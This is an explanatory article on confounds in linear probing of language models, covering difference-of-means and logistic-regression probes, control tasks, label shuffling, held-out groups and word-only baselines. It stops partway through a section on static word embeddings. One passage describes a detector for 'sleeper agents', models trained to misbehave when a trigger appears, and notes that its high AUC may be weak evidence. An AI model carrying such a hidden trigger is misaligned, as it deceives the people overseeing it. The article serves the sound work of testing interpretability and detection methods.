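# Confounds in probing experiments: separating a concept from word choice, word frequency, prompt format and labels

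## How a probe finds a concept, and how it can find something else

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. The property can be grammatical, like the tense of a verb, or abstract, like truth, ambition or pain. When a probe predicts the property well on new texts, researchers usually conclude that the model represents the property, and many describe a "truth direction" or a "pain direction" inside the model.

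Probes are easy to train and very often succeed, but their success may not depend on the concept being studied. Two sets of texts that differ in one respect nearly always differ in others too. For example, descriptions of injuries contain words that descriptions of a quiet afternoon do not, and exam questions have a layout that ordinary requests lack. Any such difference can be enough for a probe to score highly. A confound is a property that varies with the concept in the data and could explain the probe's success by itself.

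### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model starts by cutting a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither replaces the vector. Both add to it, and so Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state h after layer ℓ as

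h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

This running total is the residual stream. An activation is its value at one layer for one token.

A text of 30 tokens yields 30 activations per layer, so the experimenter has to choose what to give the probe. Two options are the last token's activation, which can carry information from all the earlier tokens, and the average over all tokens. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried both in *What are They Thinking?*, with probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. On the last token, their probes scored close to 50% before the first layer, where the activation encodes only that token, and well above 50% in every layer after it.

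Using a weighted sum to look for a concept makes sense if the model stores the concept along a straight line in activation space. This assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, holds for some features but not others (days of the week, for instance, lie on a circle). Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only relative to a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and data set; confounds enter through the data set.

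### Two formulas

Building a probe starts with a set of texts, each labeled by whether the concept is present or absent. Abdelwahab and colleagues had a language model write such texts in pairs, using a shared sentence template to keep other differences small. One of their pairs for ambition contrasts "I aim to reach a million followers this year" with "I need the followers to see this". Even so, the first sentence has a number and a deadline that the second lacks.

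A logistic-regression probe turns an activation h into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w·h is the weighted sum of the activation's entries. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for the positive texts and close to 0 for the negative ones. The vector w then serves as the concept direction.

The alternative needs no training. Average the activations of the positive texts, average those of the negative texts, and subtract:

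θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This is the difference of means. The score of a new text is θ·h, and the natural cut-off is halfway between the average scores of the two classes.

These formulas can give different directions even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), consider a model with a truth direction and a second feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it. If the second feature varies independently of truth, it averages out of both means, and the difference of means recovers the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts away from the second feature to reduce its interference, which improves classification but makes the estimate of the truth direction less accurate. If the second feature correlates with truth in the data, the subtraction doesn't remove it, and it becomes part of θ.

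A direction can also be used for steering, in which the experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and looks for changes in the output. In *The Geometry of Truth*, the difference-of-means direction from statements about cities moved LLaMA-2-13B 77% of the way from treating false statements as false to treating them as true, while the logistic-regression direction moved it 13% of the way.

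### Scoring a probe

A probe on Llama-3-8B has 4,096 weights, easily enough to fit a small set of texts by accident. Experimenters therefore set some texts aside before training and compute the score on those. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained on 70% of their texts, used 10% for tuning and tested on the remaining 20%. A held-out test guards against accidental fits but not against a confound, because the held-out texts come from the same source and contain the same coincidences.

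Accuracy is the share of texts whose scores fall on the correct side of the cut-off. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) uses no cut-off and is the chance that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative texts higher than positive ones.

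A very high AUC can be weak evidence that a probe's direction represents the intended concept. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models that developers have trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector's direction was the difference between the mean activations on prompts that answered "yes" and prompts that answered "no" to a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99. Its makers attributed this to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

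### Cleaning a direction with neutral text

Directions computed as differences of means pick up unwanted material, and a common remedy is to subtract whatever also varies in neutral text. For example, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories per emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. The resulting vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion.

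So they ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and computed the principal components of those activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They kept enough of the top components to account for 50% of the variance and removed them from every emotion vector v:

v′ = v − UUᵀv

The columns of U are the retained components, and UUᵀv is the part of v that lies along them. The step smoothed some of the token-to-token fluctuation, and the main findings held without it. Sofroniew and colleagues still expected some confounds from the data set to remain.

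That expectation is reasonable, since the step removes only what varies strongly in neutral text. It does not remove a habit of phrasing that appears only in sad stories. The step can also remove too much. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) applies it with 12,810 neutral examples and cautions that it may discard information about sentiment itself. The result also depends on which neutral text is chosen. Sofroniew and colleagues did not publish theirs, so the replication in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) uses a reconstruction of it.

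### Three kinds of confound

Confounds differ in how they come to accompany the concept, and this decides what an experimenter can do about them.

Some properties coincide with the concept only in the data at hand. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives the example of film reviews in which the word "Titanic" goes with praise because a search engine returned favourable reviews for famous films. Replacing "Titanic" with another title would not change the review's verdict. Assigning texts at random does not remove such a confound if the two sets of texts already differ. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) gives the example of social media posts with and without profanity, which may also differ in topic. The solution is to use data in which the property and the concept no longer coincide.

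A different problem arises when a property is part of how the text conveys the concept. Joshi and colleagues use the task of deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. "The differential will not grow" contradicts a sentence saying that the differential compounds to a hefty sum, but the contradiction disappears without "not". They describe the difference between "not" and "Titanic" with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text without it would produce the label. Both are zero for "Titanic". "Not" has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency, since many sentences contain it without contradicting anything.

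A good probe for contradiction should respond to "not" in the right contexts, so making it ignore the word is no solution. When Joshi and colleagues removed such necessary features from a model's representations, performance fell significantly. A probe for pain should likewise respond to words like "agony". A word can be a confound both because of its meaning and because of how the examples were written. The people who wrote the contradiction data sets often negated the first sentence to get the second, so "not" accompanies the label for both reasons.

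Finally, a property can be a consequence of the concept. Sofroniew and colleagues measured their emotion vectors at the token just before the assistant's reply, on prompts ranging from an eviction notice to a child's first steps. The "loving" vector was active in all of them, which they connect with the model's tendency to answer with empathy. A probe trained at that token to detect users in distress might instead detect that a consoling reply is coming. Better data help less with this confound, because holding the reply constant would also remove part of the effect distress has inside the model, and what remains may not be a purer measurement.

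### A worked example with two coordinates

As a simple example, let c be +1 in texts where the concept is present and −1 where it is absent, with equal numbers of each. Let s be a surface property, also +1 or −1, that agrees with c in 90% of the texts. Suppose each activation is the two-dimensional vector (c, 3s). The activations then encode both properties, but the surface property three times as strongly.

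In texts with c = +1, the average of s is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the mean activation is (1, 2.4). In texts with c = −1, it is (−1, −2.4). The difference of means is (2, 4.8), which points about 67 degrees away from the concept axis. A text's score is 2 × c + 4.8 × 3s, or 2c + 14.4s. The second term is always larger in magnitude than the first, so the score has the same sign as s, and the probe detects the surface property.

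| Texts behind the direction | Difference of means | Accuracy where s agrees with c in 90% of texts | Accuracy where s is independent of c | Accuracy where s always opposes c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s agrees with c in 90% | (2, 4.8) | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| all four combinations equally common | (2, 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On new texts from the original source, the first probe appears to work well, and its AUC of 0.99 is even higher than its accuracy. Where s is independent of c, the AUC is still 0.75 because c decides the order among texts that share the same s. A probe can therefore have an AUC well above chance while its accuracy is no better than chance. The second row shows the effect of balanced data. When all four combinations of c and s are equally common, s averages zero in both classes and drops out of the subtraction. Data sets that aim for this balance in real text have a crossed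 design.

Cleaning with neutral text would also repair the first direction if s varies in the neutral texts. The s axis would then be their main component, and removing it would leave (2, 0). If s never varies in the neutral texts, the direction stays at 67 degrees.

Logistic regression would do better than the difference of means on these numbers, since the first coordinate separates the classes perfectly and enough training would find it. Real activations are noisier. If we add normally distributed noise with variance 1 to the first coordinate, the best possible classifier for the original data has weights of (2, 0.73). It uses s because s carries information about c in those texts. It is right 93% of the time on the original data, 72% of the time where s is independent of c, and 46% of the time where s opposes c. A probe that used only the concept coordinate would be right 84% of the time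 in all three cases. Someone who chose between the two by accuracy on the original data would wrongly pick the classifier that uses s.

### The same thing in real probes

Noise is not even necessary. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can put weight on correlated features when the concept's own features already give 100% accuracy. Their proof concerns the classifier with the widest margin between the classes, which logistic regression approaches with long training. It will use the correlated features whenever these help to separate the texts closest to the boundary, because doing so widens the margin. (The noiseless example escapes because all four combinations of c and s lie equally close to the boundary.)

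Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured the effect in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one experiment, the concept was a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service and the confound was the reviewer's opinion of the food. Klein sampled the training texts so that the two opinions agreed 90% of the time, then tested the probes on reviews in which human writers had changed only the opinion of the food. Among Qwen probes with statistically equivalent AUCs, this edit moved the *service* score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service, depending on the probe. When the two opinions were independent in the training texts, the shift for the best probes fell to between 2% and 28%.

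The coincidence can exist only in the sample. In Amazon reviews, words like "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative reviews. After Klein tied them to negative sentiment in 90% of the training texts, adding or removing them moved the sentiment score of equally accurate Qwen probes by 11% to 22% of the gap between the classes. The last column of the table also has a real counterpart. After training on data in which toxicity correlated with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people, the toxicity probes with the best AUCs tended to score harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither.

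Test performance alone would not have revealed the confounds in these probes. Klein illustrates this with two scores. The first is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and the second adds half a point to the first whenever the confound is present. Both rank every positive text above every negative one, so both have an AUC of 1. Near-perfect performance is also normal for probes on a trained model. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), the median accuracy of a linear probe across 164 concepts was 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint.

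Chance is therefore a poor baseline for a probe. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations peaked at 0.97, but a classifier given only surface features of the prompts came within 17 points of it. Only those 17 points need the activations to explain them. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish a probe for c from a probe for s or for a mixture of the two. Telling them apart requires comparison with what the same method scores with random labels (a control task), with surface features only, or on texts where only one of the concept and its companion is present.

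## Random labels and held-out groups: has the probe memorised its examples?

A probe can score well on held-out texts just by learning which label goes with which word, because those texts repeat most of the words in the training texts. Researchers check for this by retraining the probe on random labels, or by testing it on words, templates or topics absent from its training data.

### The control task of 2019

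Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, that label each word of a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. A word strongly predicts its tag, so a probe could do well by recognising each word and remembering its usual tag, whether or not ELMo represents grammar.

To measure how accurate a probe could be through memorisation alone, they built a second task from the same sentences. They randomly assigned a tag to each distinct word in the corpus, with common tags more likely than rare ones, and gave every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context. If "dog" was assigned the adverb tag, it was labelled an adverb in every sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same activations with the new tags and tested it on held-out sentences. No rule of grammar predicts these tags,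 so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. At best, it correctly tags every test word that also occurred in training and a few of the others by chance.

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
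| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A multilayer probe is a small neural network that can learn curved as well as straight boundaries between classes. It was no better than the linear probe on the real tags, but it could memorise far more random tags. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 made it much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

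Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first two layers. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer's higher accuracy might come from easier access to word identity rather than a better representation of grammar. Even with an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, probes reached 96.3% accuracy, but selectivity was only 20.6.

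Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe memorised its examples. The control score measures how well a probe of that kind can do using word identity, but the probe trained on the real tags may have used something else.

### Shuffling labels item by item

Several recent papers use a simpler control. They shuffle the labels across all items, so two occurrences of the same word can get different labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) does this for probes that sort activations into three classes according to the evidence available to the model. Shuffling reduced accuracy from 69–91%, depending on the model, to an average of 33.2%, almost exactly chance. The paper concludes that its probes depend on meaningful labels and do not simply separate arbitrary classes.

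That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. A dataset might have ten words, five for animals and five for tools, each appearing in 100 sentences labelled "animal" or "tool". One probe could read only which of the ten words is present, while another could read only the category and be unable to tell a dog from a cow. Both would label every held-out sentence correctly.

If we shuffle the labels across the 1,000 sentences, about half of the "dog" sentences are labelled "animal" and half are labelled "tool". Neither the word "dog" nor the fact that a dog is an animal then helps predict the label, so both probes fall to 50% accuracy.

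If we instead pick five of the ten words at random and give all their sentences one label, and the other five words' sentences the other label, the word-identity probe learns the new labels perfectly, while the category probe averages 64% accuracy over all 252 ways of picking the five words. In the most common case, three of the animals share one label and two have the other, so the category probe's best guess is right 60% of the time.

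| What the probe reads | Real labels | Labels shuffled across sentences | One random label per word | Real labels, new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word identity only | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Category only | 100% | 50% | 64% | 100% |

Shuffling labels by sentence gives both probes an apparent selectivity of 50 points. Assigning one random label to each word instead reduces selectivity to zero for the word-identity probe and 36 points for the category probe. The last column comes from training on eight of the words and testing on the other two.

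Similarly, when Abdelwahab and colleagues trained their ambition probes on random labels, accuracy dropped to around 50%. They took this as a sign that the probes were not learning the concept by themselves. But a probe on the average of the word vectors, before the first layer, was already 87% accurate.

An item-level shuffle is still worth running, although it cannot rule out a probe that recognises words. It gives the chance level when classes are unequal, and a score above that level would show that test labels had leaked into training.

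Readers also cannot tell from a control's name which kind it is. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) cites Hewitt and Liang for a control on 191 multiple-choice questions for vision-language models, and gives each question one fixed random answer. The words in Hewitt and Liang's control recurred, so a probe could reuse what it had memorised. Here each question occurs only once, so a probe cannot predict the random answer to a question in the test set. The control is in effect an item-level shuffle, and its "selectivity" is little more than accuracy minus chance.

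### A test case: invented nouns and their shapes

In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) trained small language models on an invented language in which each noun named a kind of object with a fixed shape. In "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", "mundi" is the shape of all blickets, while the colour and texture words vary. A linear probe then tried to identify which of ten shapes went with the noun, using the model's activation just before it predicted the shape word. The probe was right 99.2% of the time at layer 6, compared with 11.5% for a control with "100 random shuffles of the label assignment". Cacioli concluded that the models encode the link between noun and shape, not just which noun is present.

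The description of the control fits a shuffle by noun or by item, but the result suggests a shuffle by item. The probe had 80 items and each model had learned only 32 nouns, so most items shared their noun with at least one other. If each noun had kept a single random shape, the probe could have memorised that shape from one item and used it on another with the same noun, and the control would have scored well above 11.5%. This would not apply if Cacioli had kept all the items for a noun in the same part of the three-way data split, but the paper does not mention doing so.

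Shuffling labels by item would reduce accuracy to about 10% even if the probe recognised only nouns, so the 87-point gap does not support the conclusion that the regular models represent shape. Cacioli also probed models trained on data in which the fixed feature could be shape, colour or texture, depending on the noun. These probes still reached about 87%, probably in large part by recognising nouns. Probes on the regular models scored 12 points higher, and this much smaller gap is better evidence that those models represent shape.

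### Controls for position, frequency and word sequences

A probe can exploit position in the text as well as words. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) faced this problem in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They copied activations from a model's written reasoning, one at a time, into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. A linear probe then had to predict from each activation whether copying it led to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do reasonably well just by estimating how far into the reasoning each activation came from.

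Their first control gives all activations at the same position one fixed random label. This is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words. Their second control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so that each position keeps its true success rate but the link to individual questions disappears. They measured selectivity as a difference in AUC, averaged over 25 tasks:

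| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the real probe | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUC with one random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| AUC with labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity | 0.284 | 0.263 |

Shuffling labels within each position tests more directly whether the probes rely on position, because it preserves only the real relationship between position and label. That relationship raises the AUC by 0.03 to 0.05 above chance, so position explains little of the real probes' success. Question difficulty might explain more. The shuffle breaks the link between labels and questions, so a probe that only recognised easy questions would also appear selective.

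Other shuffles preserve more of the data's structure. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), each sequence has a label at every position, and the control swaps whole series of labels between sequences. This keeps the typical label at each position and the way one label follows another. On a parity task, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real ones reached at least 99.97%. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) shuffles word categories only among tokens of similar frequency, length and character type, so a probe that relies on those properties can still use them in the control. It uses 20 shuffles per category, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and the real probe has to beat every shuffle to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

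Random labels can also make selectivity misleadingly high or low. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two Pythia models. Some of the probes predicted statistics of word sequences, such as how likely a token is after the one before it. For the control, they gave each pair or triple of tokens a random value. The test set contained only pairs and triples that were absent from training, so memorising these values could not help. The control probes had a negative R², meaning they predicted worse than always guessing the average. Selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control's, so it came out higher than the real probe's own score.

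The control, which gives each word a random label, could be too easy on grammatical tasks, where training and test data share words. Two of these tasks were to predict a word's distance from the word it depends on and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both depend heavily on context, and the random labels were easier to learn than the correct answers. Selectivity was negative at all 19 training checkpoints, although it rose steadily as the models trained. Negative selectivity therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks the information.

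### Who learns the random labels?

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that the model cannot already contain random labels, so only the probe can learn them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found an exception in *Probing via Prompting*. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the text, rather than a separate classifier. The prefix was trained so that GPT-2 itself would produce the part of speech as its next token.

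This prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the control task, against 69.58% for a multilayer probe and 48.75% for logistic regression. On real tags it scored 94.28%, so its selectivity was 19.8 points, the lowest of the three. A different check gave the opposite ranking, with the prompt-based probe learning the least on its own. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones, the prompt-based probe scored only 13.14% on the real tags, barely more than it would get by always guessing the most common tag, while the multilayer probe still scored 47.89%.

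They then ran the control task on the random network. Control accuracy was lower than on the trained network for every probe: it fell from 74.48% to 7.66% for the prompt-based probe, from 69.58% to 45.71% for the multilayer probe and from 48.75% to 35.76% for logistic regression. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the probe. To predict a word's random tag, a probe first has to identify the word, and a trained model makes that easier.

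So selectivity is a poor way to rank probes by how much they learn on their own. The objection matters less to someone looking for confounds, who needs to know how well a given probe could do on a given model by recognising words. The control measures this, whether that performance is due to the probe or the model.

### When random labels cannot help

Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This is true only if memorisation was the only other explanation for the probe's accuracy. The first probe in the two-coordinate example detected only the surface property and was still 90% accurate. With shuffled labels its accuracy falls to 50%, so its selectivity is 40 points even though it does not detect the concept.

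Random labels are unrelated to the concept, but also to sentence length, rare words and anything else that went along with it, so a control that uses them can't show which of these the probe learned. Giving each word its own random label has the same weakness. If the positive texts contain rarer words, a probe can learn that rarity goes with the real label without memorising any particular word, but rarity doesn't help it predict the random labels.

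### Holding out whole groups

Testing on new groups examines the trained probe itself, and it can detect reliance on some of these correlated properties as well as memorisation. The experimenter groups the texts by whatever the probe might be relying on and puts each whole group in either the training data or the test data. This is easy with single words, as in the last column of the ten-word table. Whole texts always share some words, so experimenters usually group them by template, topic or type of scenario.

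A probe can also score well on a test position because it was trained on neighbouring positions. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives models long sequences from a random process with hidden states, and trains probes to recover the probabilities of those states. The probabilities change slowly, so a random split puts test positions between training positions with nearly the same answer. Usually this made little difference: the median R² was 0.986 with a random split and 0.976 on entirely new sequences. For one process read by Qwen3.5-9B, though, R² fell from 0.88 to 0.74. Only the stricter tests showed that the probes got steadily worse as one parameter of the process increased.

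*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) withholds two complete families of templates from training, so exact wording cannot carry over to the test. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) go further and hold out types of scenario. Their probes predict features of a story that bear on blame, such as whether a person acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm. For the stories they wrote themselves, they trained on seven types of scenario and tested on the eighth, rotating which type they held out. For stories adapted from Reddit, they used ordinary random splits. The best probes approached 90%, but that figure combines both kinds of story, so it only partly reflects performance on unfamiliar scenarios.

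Which groups are held out matters as much as how the labels are shuffled. Wang and colleagues also tested whether a probe could tell if the next verb would be singular or plural, with no sentence opening shared between the training and test data. Many of the test openings still ended in words seen in training. A lookup table that used only the last word was right 84.7% of the time, against about 93% for the probe.

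Holding out a larger group makes the test harder, but it also makes a failure harder to interpret. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that estimate a language learner's level from an essay. Exam boards set different topics at different levels, so a probe can use topic as a stand-in for ability. The study therefore withheld one entire collection of essays from training at a time, and the probes failed to generalise to it. Reliance on topic would explain this, but so could differences in language or marking standards between collections. Withholding a collection can lower the score of a probe that relies on topic, but it doesn't stop the probe from learning to do so, because the link between topic and level remains in the training data.

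A partial drop is easier to interpret when the new groups have a control too. Mehrafarin and Konstas applied each of their Llama probes to the other 24 tasks. The average AUC fell from 0.84 on a probe's own task to 0.71 on other tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 on tasks of a different type. Probes trained on labels shuffled within positions reached only 0.518 on other tasks. The original probes therefore detect something other than position that the tasks share.

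A probe that passes on held-out groups may still be detecting a confound, because a new group exposes a confound only if its relation to the label is different there. If the pain texts in every scenario mention body parts and the neutral texts never do, a probe that detects body words will pass on each new scenario.

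## Vocabulary: how much can be decoded from the words alone?

Texts about the same thing tend to use the same words. Stories about grief mention funerals and sympathy cards no matter who died, so a probe can still detect grief from vocabulary when it is tested on held-out topics or templates. Researchers measure how much can be decoded from vocabulary alone by running the same analysis on the same texts without a language model.

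### How words become a direction

The effect is easiest to see before the first layer, where each token still has its own fixed vector. Write e(w) for the vector of word w, f⁺(w) for the average share of a positive text's words that are w, and f⁻(w) for the same share in negative texts. If the experimenter averages the vectors in each text, the difference of means is

θ = Σ (f⁺(w) − f⁻(w)) e(w)

where the sum runs over all words. A word that is equally common in both classes drops out. Every other word pulls the direction towards its own vector or away from it, depending on which class it favours. The score of a new text is the average of θ·e(v) over its words v, so each word contributes a fixed amount whatever its context.

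Words that never occurred in the training texts also get a score. "Hearse" may be missing from the training stories, but it occurs in the same kinds of text as "funeral" and "coffin", so its vector resembles theirs and θ·e(hearse) is high. This means a probe can succeed even on texts that avoid every word on a forbidden list.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) sorts descriptions into ten emotions, so guessing is right 10% of the time. A classifier that used only which words occurred was right 54.6% of the time, and a probe on the initial token vectors reached 54.5%. The best probe on a later layer reached 63.6%.

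Later layers add to these vectors without replacing them, so word identity can persist. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with sets of three sentences. For example, "a small dog beside a large cat" and "a big cat next to a little dog" mean the same, but a third sentence, "a large dog beside a small cat", contains exactly the same words as the first. A layer passes if it places the two paraphrases closer to each other than to the third sentence.

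Models did better in their later layers, but failures were still common there on the harder of two data sets. Even models trained to compare meanings struggled when only an attribute or a relation changed. Using a middle layer does not solve the problem either. Rizwan and colleagues found the most failures around the middle of the models, even though the exact token was hardest to recover there.

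### Word form against meaning

The word "bank" can mean a lender or a riverside, and two different words can share one meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used both facts to compare the influence of form and meaning in nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They paired sentences containing 407 ambiguous words in four ways: same word and same meaning, same word only, same meaning only, or neither. For each pair, they measured how similar the activity inside the MLP was at the target word.

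Sharing a word produced more similarity than sharing a meaning in every model. Their measure of the difference is

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both − neither)

If the two effects are additive, the word's share of the total is (1 + R)/2. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from about 87% to 65%. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average R was 0.45, which gives a share of about 72%. Ait Hou and Hwa report an interaction below 0.04 in all models, which supports the assumption that the effects are additive. In LLaMA-2-70B, however, the gap between the two middle conditions is only 0.041, barely above that limit, so the 72% is a rough estimate.

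They also argue that the models do not merely inherit the effect from their input vectors, because in the models that generate text from left to right, R is slightly higher in the first layer than for the input vectors. In GPT-2, R is 0.713 for the input vectors, 0.735 in the first layer, and below both from the second layer onwards. R would follow much the same pattern if the models inherited word identity from the input vectors and it faded as they added context.

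These results concern similarity, but a probe can read meaning even when it is a small part of an activation. Fewer than 1% of neurons responded very differently to the two senses of a word, yet a probe on those neurons identified the sense 91% of the time, compared with 69% for a probe on randomly chosen neurons. The 91% is probably inflated because the neurons were chosen by their response to the senses. The measurements also come from the ambiguous word's own token, where the word's identity should be strongest. The balance between word identity and meaning could be quite different at the last token of a long text.

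Word form also took up few enough directions to be removed. Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average activation of each word's synonyms from the word's own activation, then found the main directions among these differences. Removing 20 of these directions closed 37% to 51% of the gap between sharing a word and sharing a meaning, and removing 50 reversed the gap.

### Controls that use only the text

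The simplest control counts words from a list, such as "sad" and "mourn". A more common one is TF-IDF, which learns from the training texts which words matter. It represents each text by one number per word,

number of times the word occurs × log(N / n)

where N is the number of texts and n the number that contain the word. Common words like "the" therefore count for little. Logistic regression then predicts the label from these numbers. The method also works with pairs of words or with short runs of characters (character n-grams), which connect "mourning" with "mourner".

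Static word embeddings add information from a large outside corpus. Each word has one vector, which summarises the words it tends to occur with, and a text is represented by the average of its words' vectors. Static entity vectors do the same for particular people and places, so Paris in France and Paris in Texas have different vectors.

| Control | What it can use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
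| Keyword counts | Words chosen in advance | Every other word |
| TF-IDF | Any word or short phrase in the training texts | Words absent from training |
| Character n-grams | Parts of words as well | Related words with different spellings |
| Averaged static word embeddings | Similarity between words, learned elsewhere | Word order and meaning in context |
| Static entity vectors | Associations of one particular person or place | Anything that depends on the sentence |

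The controls are ordered by what each can exploit, but one that can exploit more does not always score higher. With enough labelled texts, TF-IDF can learn a great deal. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), its AUC for toxicity rose from 0.84 with 500 labels to 0.90 with about 5,000. A probe's inputs already encode what the model learned about words, so a comparison on a small training set favours the probe.

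Some concepts can be decoded almost entirely from the words alone. TF-IDF reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). On sentiment it scored 0.83, against 0.97 for a method that used activations. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* attributes this gap to phrases like "not bad", whose sentiment depends on how the words combine. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) classifies steps in models' written reasoning. Probes on activations beat the best word-only classifier overall, but the words did slightly better for the step of breaking a problem into parts, because models introduce it with stock expressions.

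A text baseline is also a harder test than shuffled labels. Yu and colleagues trained blame probes that beat shuffled labels in all five of their models. They report that the probes beat TF-IDF across most layers in only the three largest models.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) probed four models for the level of an exam question in Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks in six levels from remembering to creating. Questions at each level have typical verbs, such as "define" for remembering and "design" for creating. The probes identified the level about 90% of the time, compared with 73% for a TF-IDF baseline and 62% for sentence embeddings from a separate neural network. Chance was 16.7%.

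Raimondi and Gabbrielli conclude that surface wording does not fully explain the probes' accuracy. This holds for the two baselines they ran, but the remaining 17 points need not come from a representation of difficulty. With only 1,128 questions, TF-IDF must learn "define", "state" and "name" separately, while a language model already represents them as similar. Averaged static word vectors would have tested whether this similarity explains the gap. The sentence embeddings are no substitute, since they did worse than TF-IDF and evidently blur the verbs that indicate difficulty.

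The errors are mixed evidence on whether the probes detect more than wording. Most of the probes' mistakes were between neighbouring levels, as expected if the models represented the levels in order, while the word classifiers' errors were more scattered. But the probes also confused "apply" with "create", which are not neighbours. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suspect this is because both kinds of question are often phrased as commands.

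### Places and dates without a language model

In 2024 Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2 to predict where places are and when historical figures died. They described their findings as the basic ingredients of a world model rather than a large collection of superficial statistics. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated their analysis on such statistics by replacing Llama-2's activations with static word embeddings. He kept their 39,585 places, 37,539 figures, linear decoder and train-test split. The main embeddings were GloVe, trained on Wikipedia and news text, and Word2Vec, trained on Google News. Both represent each word with 300 numbers, and for names with several words he averaged the word vectors.

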